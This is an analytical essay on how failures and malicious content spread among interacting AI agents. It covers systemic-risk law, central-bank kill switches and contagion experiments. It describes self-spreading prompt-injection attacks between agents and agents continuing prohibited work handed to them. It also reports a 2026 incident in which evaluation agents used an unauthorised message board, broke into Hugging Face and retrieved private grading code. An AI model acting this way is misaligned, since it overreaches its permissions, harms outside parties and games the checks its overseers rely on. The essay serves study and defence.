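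One of its hypothetical examples is an AI system that controls the cooling water for a data centre where other AI systems are trained or run. A fault in the first system could then stop many others. The danger would be greater if the AI that controls the water ran in the same data centre, because each would then depend on the other. Manual controls, spare cooling or a backup in another data centre could remove that dependence, so the risk depends on engineering details that the example leaves out.

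Kolt and colleagues conclude that governments should be able to act early, on a large scale and with rules that adapt to new information. They compare AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders helps most before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. If a popular automated trading tool had a dangerous flaw, regulators might have to act before all the damage was visible, and they would have to reach everyone who used it. Human checks may be too slow for that, so Kolt and colleagues accept that automated oversight may become necessary despite its risks.

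The preprint *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* adds that the downsides of delay often multiply, while those of early action often grow only steadily. That holds if the reproduction number is above 1. If it is lower, failures die out on their own, and waiting for better information may be sensible. The preprint gives no such figure for AI agents. It says that the case for early action depends on how closely an AI system is connected to others, and that systems in closed environments probably pose less severe risks.

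*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) relies mainly on the law on people who act for others and the economics of delegation, rather than on models of cascading failure. Its central question is whether an agent will faithfully and safely pursue the goals a user sets, but an agent that does so perfectly could still contribute to a cascade.

### "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

Kolt and colleagues also criticise the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk. They say it arguably equates systemic risk with large-scale harm and overlooks how risks cascade through connected systems. As evidence, they quote its reference to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, rights or society.

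Kolt and colleagues leave out important parts of the definition. Under the full text, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of the negative effects they quote. It must also be a risk "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

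So the definition mentions spread, and because it includes "reach" as an alternative, it doesn't rest only on foreseeable harm. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, goes further, referring to models' interactions and use of tools, to interference with critical infrastructure, and to an event that sets off a "chain reaction" affecting as much as an entire city. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties of their own, though this one shows that the drafters had cascades in mind.

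A narrower version of the criticism still holds. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes "vertical" spread down the value chain, from a model's developer to companies that build products on the model and then to their customers. It contrasts this with the "horizontal" spread among users that the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, addresses. A flaw that spreads vertically reaches many products from one source, which is closer to correlated failure than to agents passing failures to one another.

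The definition's link to the most advanced models is a bigger obstacle. If thousands of agents on older, cheaper models set off a chain of failures in a power market, the damage could be enormous, but the risk might fall outside the definition because it is not specific to the capabilities of the leading models. A model can also drop out of the definition when better ones appear, even if people use it as before. Hacker and colleagues propose defining systemic risk separately from deciding which companies must meet the strictest duties. Lawmakers could then exempt small firms from those duties without implying that their models are harmless.

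The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists "compounding effects" among the features that can contribute to systemic risk. But its specified risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, with no separate entry for failures among interacting agents.

Hacker and colleagues propose broadening the concept to cover one widely used model, several models that fail together, AI built into online platforms, and AI built into institutions such as courts or banks. The second category includes failures across many autonomous agents. Their legal analysis is detailed, but they test their framework on cases of discrimination, false output and environmental damage. The paper therefore shows a gap in the law more convincingly than it shows that cascades among agents are likely.

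### Accumulation into catastrophe

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who also contributed to the Cooperative AI Foundation's report, takes the idea of cascades furthest. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden catastrophe caused by a superintelligent system with one that builds up from smaller harms. On this second, "accumulative" hypothesis, no single system has to be capable of destroying civilisation. AI gradually weakens economies, political institutions and public trust until some triggering event causes a collapse from which humanity can't recover.

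The paper illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are open to attack, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has destroyed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Blackouts lead to market crashes and riots, mutual distrust prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

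Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread around the world, but weaker evidence that it can cause permanent collapse, because economies and supply chains recovered. The story also doesn't illustrate the hypothesis well. The hypothesis is that a modest shock could cause collapse once society is fragile, but a coordinated attack on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society.

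Kasirzadeh answers the objection that such a process would be too complex to predict by arguing that its complexity is a reason to monitor it. Separate bodies could watch different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators look for systemic risk. Kasirzadeh leaves open which warning signs they should look for and how different feedback loops interact, and calls for simulations to test and refine the hypothesis. The paper describes a possible route to catastrophe but does not estimate its likelihood.

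### Infrastructure, banks and kill switches

Work on agents in infrastructure also relies largely on scenarios. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, imagined an electricity network in which trading agents follow one another and make prices unstable, and a welfare system in which interacting agents end up scoring citizens. They wrote that research on such risks was only beginning. The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) have issued joint guidance on agents in infrastructure, but it doesn't measure how often one agent's failure spreads to another.

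In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, considered how autonomous agents could affect markets and payments. In *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, Constantin (2026) reported Breeden's concern that many firms might use agents with similar training and data, which would then react to a shock in the same way at the same moment.

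That would begin as correlated failure and could then turn into a fire sale. More variety among agents might prevent the correlated failure, and a trading halt could interrupt the fire sale.

Breeden's speech was a warning about what might come. According to Computer Weekly, Breeden said trading firms were using autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank had told Parliament in April that it was running scenario analyses and simulations, partly to test whether herding by AI agents could make a sell-off worse, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

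Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve warned in 2026 that AI agents could make bank runs faster. A run can spread by contagion, when depositors withdraw money because others are doing so. A run could also begin without contagion if many people's agents followed the same rule and reacted to the same news. In both cases, automatic withdrawals would give a bank less time to raise cash or seek help.

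Breeden said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that people could not realistically approve every action. Seers (2026) reported that the Bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if AI agents malfunctioned. It was also considering whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption. That could contain a failure at a single bank, but it would help less if both banks depended on the same faulty model.

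A kill switch for particular agents would work only if someone could tell in time which ones were faulty. Halting the whole market avoids that problem, but it also stops traders who might have bought. The prospect of a halt can also make traders rush to sell before it begins. This "magnet effect" may have worsened the falls in China's stock market in 2016, and automated agents could rush to sell much faster than people.

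## Do failures spread among AI agents as the model predicts?

Experiments show that failures can pass from one AI agent to another, but how far they spread depends heavily on whether agents can check what they receive. In the most direct comparison so far, an error that reached every agent from a shared source did several times more damage than the same error given to one agent. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small systems built for testing. The main exception is an incident among OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

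### Planted errors

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested contagion in teams of agents built with six widely used frameworks, the software developers use to connect agents. They gave only the first agent in each team a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They counted an agent as infected if its output relied on the notice, but not if it rejected the notice. In five of the six frameworks the whole team ended up infected, including teams in which some agents were assigned to review the others' work.

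The error clearly passed between agents, but the test made this easy. The researchers had written the notice into the first agent's standing instructions, and the other agents probably had little to check it against. When the researchers instead inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final result, except in one setting, where it did in 47% of runs. More deceptive wording raised the rate to 77–100% in five frameworks and 32–52% in the sixth.

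Xie and colleagues modeled the spread of errors with a disease-like rule, in which each contact carries a separate risk. Their curves fitted the data closely, and agents that had adopted an error dropped it in at most 2.5% of rounds. But they compared this rule only with a variant of itself, not with a threshold rule like Watts's.

Another of their results fits the disease-like rule poorly. In two frameworks where a central agent assigns work to the others, an error planted in the central agent infected every agent, but one planted in a worker produced infection rates of only 10% and 16%. The fitted chance of transmission in teams with this structure was 67% per contact, so a worker's error should usually have reached the central agent and then the other agents. A threshold rule would explain the low rates, because one worker is a small share of the central agent's neighbours, but they would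 also be explained if the central agent checks what workers send it.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared contagion from one agent with errors from a shared source. They ran six team designs on three Qwen models, using questions that require facts from several documents. They gave the same factual error either to every agent that read the task material or to just one, while the rest received the original material. The shared error lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while the single agent's error lowered it by only about 2 to 4.

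Most of the damage from a single agent's error therefore never reached the final answer, probably because other agents had better information. The notice in Xie and colleagues' test was harder to contradict. The comparison doesn't completely separate the two mechanisms, since agents that all start with the same error can also reinforce it by talking to each other. The damage also depended on team design. With one of the models, the shared error cut accuracy from 38% to 8% when agents exchanged messages in a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% when they worked in rounds of feedback.

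Yu and colleagues also measured how strongly each agent responded to an error in its input, and combined these responses along the team's links to predict the effect on the final output. The predictions ranked the experimental conditions well, with a correlation of 0.84, against 0.47 for a method that ignored the links. In this model, doubling the original error doubles the predicted effect, so there is no tipping point like the one that makes Watts's cascades abrupt. However, a tipping point might not show up in teams this small.

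Agents can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), each agent in a chain received the original question and all earlier answers. Over chains of three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Agents corrected or weakened 54.6% of the individual claims that the researchers tracked from one agent to the next, and made 7.3% worse. But agents also deleted or wrongly "corrected" some claims, and factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9%.

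However, the published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always came first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. LLaMA's overall score matches the last agent's score in the three-agent chains to six decimal places. The improvement may therefore be partly because LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims than the other two models, whatever its position.

### Who checks whom

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs. It is the source of the widely quoted figure that teams of agents amplify errors 17.2-fold. That figure applies to agents that work separately and whose results the system pools without checking. These agents exchange nothing, so no error passes from one to another. When a central agent checked the work first, errors were amplified 4.4-fold.

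*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) explains the difference with basic probability. Suppose ten agents each do one part of a job, each has a 1% chance of making a mistake, and any mistake ruins the job. The job fails about 9.6% of the time, nearly ten times as often as a single agent. If a checker catches three quarters of the mistakes, the job fails about 2.5% of the time. The job fails more often than a single agent because it has many parts, even if no mistake spreads from one agent to another. On this reasoning, a drop from 17.2 to 4.4 corresponds to a checker that catches about 74% of errors.

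Kim and colleagues measured errors in the record of the agents' work, not in the final outcome, so the figure also doesn't mean that teams fail 17 times as often as single agents. That would be possible only if single agents failed less than 6% of the time, and they failed far more often than that on many of the tasks. Teams performed anywhere from 81% better than a single agent on financial reasoning to 70% worse on planning.

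Xie and colleagues built a safeguard that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. If a claim contradicts the record, the safeguard blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the evidence. If a claim is uncertain, the safeguard either labels it or looks it up, depending on the mode. On average across three frameworks, the three modes kept the error out of the final result in 89%, 93% and 94% of runs. The rate fell to 58% in the worst combination of framework, mode and type of attack.

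By contrast, asking each agent to review its own work kept the error out in 32% of runs. The strictest mode of the safeguard processed about 4.5 times as much text for each usable result. It also looked claims up in a knowledge base the researchers had built, so it may do worse where no reliable reference exists.

Letting the safeguard find errors but not block them barely helped, keeping 3% of final results clean, compared with 2% without any safeguard. Blocking can also disrupt the teams' work. Two rival methods kept the error out in 79% and 76% of runs, but the teams produced a usable result in only 11% and 16% of runs.

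### Malicious content

Researchers have also built malicious content that spreads from agent to agent. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran 2,250 trials with five models and recorded an overall success rate of 63%. The rate ranged from 40% for the most resistant model to 84% for the least resistant. They multiplied these rates by an assumed five contacts per cycle to get reproduction numbers of 2.0 to 4.2. In their projection for 40,000 agents, about 95% would be infected at any time, even with the most resistant model and with operators clearing 5% of infections in each cycle.

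That projection assumes uniform mixing, in which all agents have similar numbers of contacts and are equally likely to meet any other agent. Zhang and colleagues only tested chains of up to five steps. They also found that an existing setting that isolates agents stopped the attack completely, but hardly any of the public set-ups they examined used it.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) simulated assistants that had no direct connection but whose users exchanged documents, and tracked who came into contact with whom. In 12 runs with 30 assistants each, 53% of the infected assistants infected no others, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Early in each run, an infected assistant infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, yet growth was roughly linear, with about one new infection every two time steps.

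Growth was slow mainly because contact was rare. When an uninfected assistant read a document, it encountered the malicious content 18% to 55% of the time, depending on the model, and it adopted the content in 69% to 100% of those encounters. The outbreaks still eventually reached 60% to 100% of the assistants. Uneven contact may therefore give people more time to respond without much reducing how many assistants are eventually infected.

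The two studies used different attacks, models and routes of transmission, so comparing them is not a controlled test of uniform mixing. Both attacks were also engineered, and ordinary errors may spread much less easily.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had separate tasks, but many of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigation counted roughly 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

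Wu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent suggest that contagion could explain this. An agent may rarely start a prohibited course of action but readily continue one that another agent has begun. They tested four models in 20 scenarios. The agents did something prohibited in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of tasks when they received a record of prohibited work already under way. The rates with this record were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the same harm directly.

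The experiment shows that agents can be susceptible, but it doesn't show a cascade, because the researchers didn't test whether the behaviour would pass along a chain of agents. The agents also received the record as work already in progress, with an instruction to continue, which may have influenced them more than another agent's post on a board would.

Shared aims are another possible explanation. METR concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to one internal research model. Many copies of that model, given hard tasks and similar incentives, could have arrived at the same shortcut independently. Contagion through the board also can't explain how the first agents found it. Wu and colleagues leave open whether those agents used a hidden channel, had common instructions or discovered it separately.

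Both explanations could be true, since shared aims could have made many agents receptive while the board let them pool their work. OpenAI says that five agents built on other agents' work to retrieve private grading code, so useful material passed between agents, but the aim itself may not have spread that way. Comparing otherwise identical agents with and without access to the board would help distinguish the two explanations.

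### Shared models and herding

Algorithmic monoculture can do harm even when the shared algorithm is better than what it replaces. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this in 2021 with a model of employers who hire from the same pool of candidates. An employer that makes its own ranking may spot a good candidate whom another has underrated, but employers that share a ranking all repeat its mistakes. As a result, the employers as a group can end up with worse hires even though each one gains by adopting the more accurate ranking.

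A vote can produce a similar effect. If three independent agents are each wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If three copies of a better model are each wrong 15% of the time, always on the same questions, the majority is also wrong 15% of the time.

Using models from different companies may not make their errors independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. For a question with three wrong options, chance alone would produce 33% agreement. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

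The central banks' fear of herding combines this problem with contagion, since traders who herd copy others and disregard their own information. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the US Federal Reserve repeated classic herding experiments with language models in 2025. The models relied more on their own information than people had, and so herded less, but they could still herd when instructed to maximise profit. However, agents don't have to copy one another to produce the simultaneous reaction that Breeden warned about.

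Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested three models from different companies, and all three sold their entire holding after one fake headline. In a simulated market with 400 agents that made similar decisions, the headline caused a crash in every run, as correlated failure turned into a fire sale. Even without a fake headline, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash like the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%.

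None of the 300 runs with a fake headline triggered the trading pause that US exchanges apply to individual large stocks. Both effects disappeared when Wang and Saxena added controls to the agents themselves, either an automatic freeze on their orders or a fixed limit on losses. These controls worked without waiting for the language model to respond.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated AI agents that manage savings for many clients and asked whether their shared models or their shared rules caused market-wide selling. At the current concentration of consumer AI, the agents' opinions varied only as much as those of about two independent investors. But that did not increase market-wide selling, because shared opinions mostly moved money from one stock to another. The selling came from synchronised automation, such as rules that cut every client's holdings when prices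 become volatile.

Extreme selling fell by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients, when the agents had different risk settings, spread their trades over several days and faced a circuit breaker that capped their combined share of trading. Spreading clients across more AI providers changed extreme selling by only 0.2%. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents that held 10% of the market deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points.

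Kohli's agents are equations rather than live language models, and the simulation applies its automatic risk rules separately from the AI models' outputs. This makes it less surprising that a change of provider had no effect. If the models' outputs determined when agents sold, as in Wang and Saxena's tests, a shared model could directly cause synchronised selling. In Kohli's simulation, today's concentration of providers also made the potential reach of a single compromised provider about 5.7 times as large as in a diversified market.

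### Where agents differ from nodes

An AI agent can read a message and refuse or correct it, which a node in Watts's model cannot do. Its response depends on the wording, who sent the message and what other information it has, so a transmission rate measured with one message may be a poor predictor of the rate for another. Epidemic models can include recovery, but usually at a fixed rate, whereas one good piece of evidence might correct many agents at once.

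More capable models won't necessarily make better use of this ability. *Position* (2026), a paper on how connections among agents affect safety, reports that large models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed more independent. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the largest model was the most accurate to begin with, but its teams' accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 percentage points when every agent received the same error.

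Agents that share an aim also differ from nodes because they may seek out the information that changes their behaviour and create new connections to get it. A virus spreads through contacts that people already have. The message board in the OpenAI incident was a connection outside the evaluation's design, so a map of the intended connections would have missed it.

Even the existing links are hard to list. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents and found that, in one, two supposedly separate runs could exchange data by default. Connections between organisations are even harder to oversee, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that failures there can fall outside any single organisation's controls. Applying Watts's condition to agents in everyday use requires knowing their numbers of links and their thresholds, which none of these studies measured.
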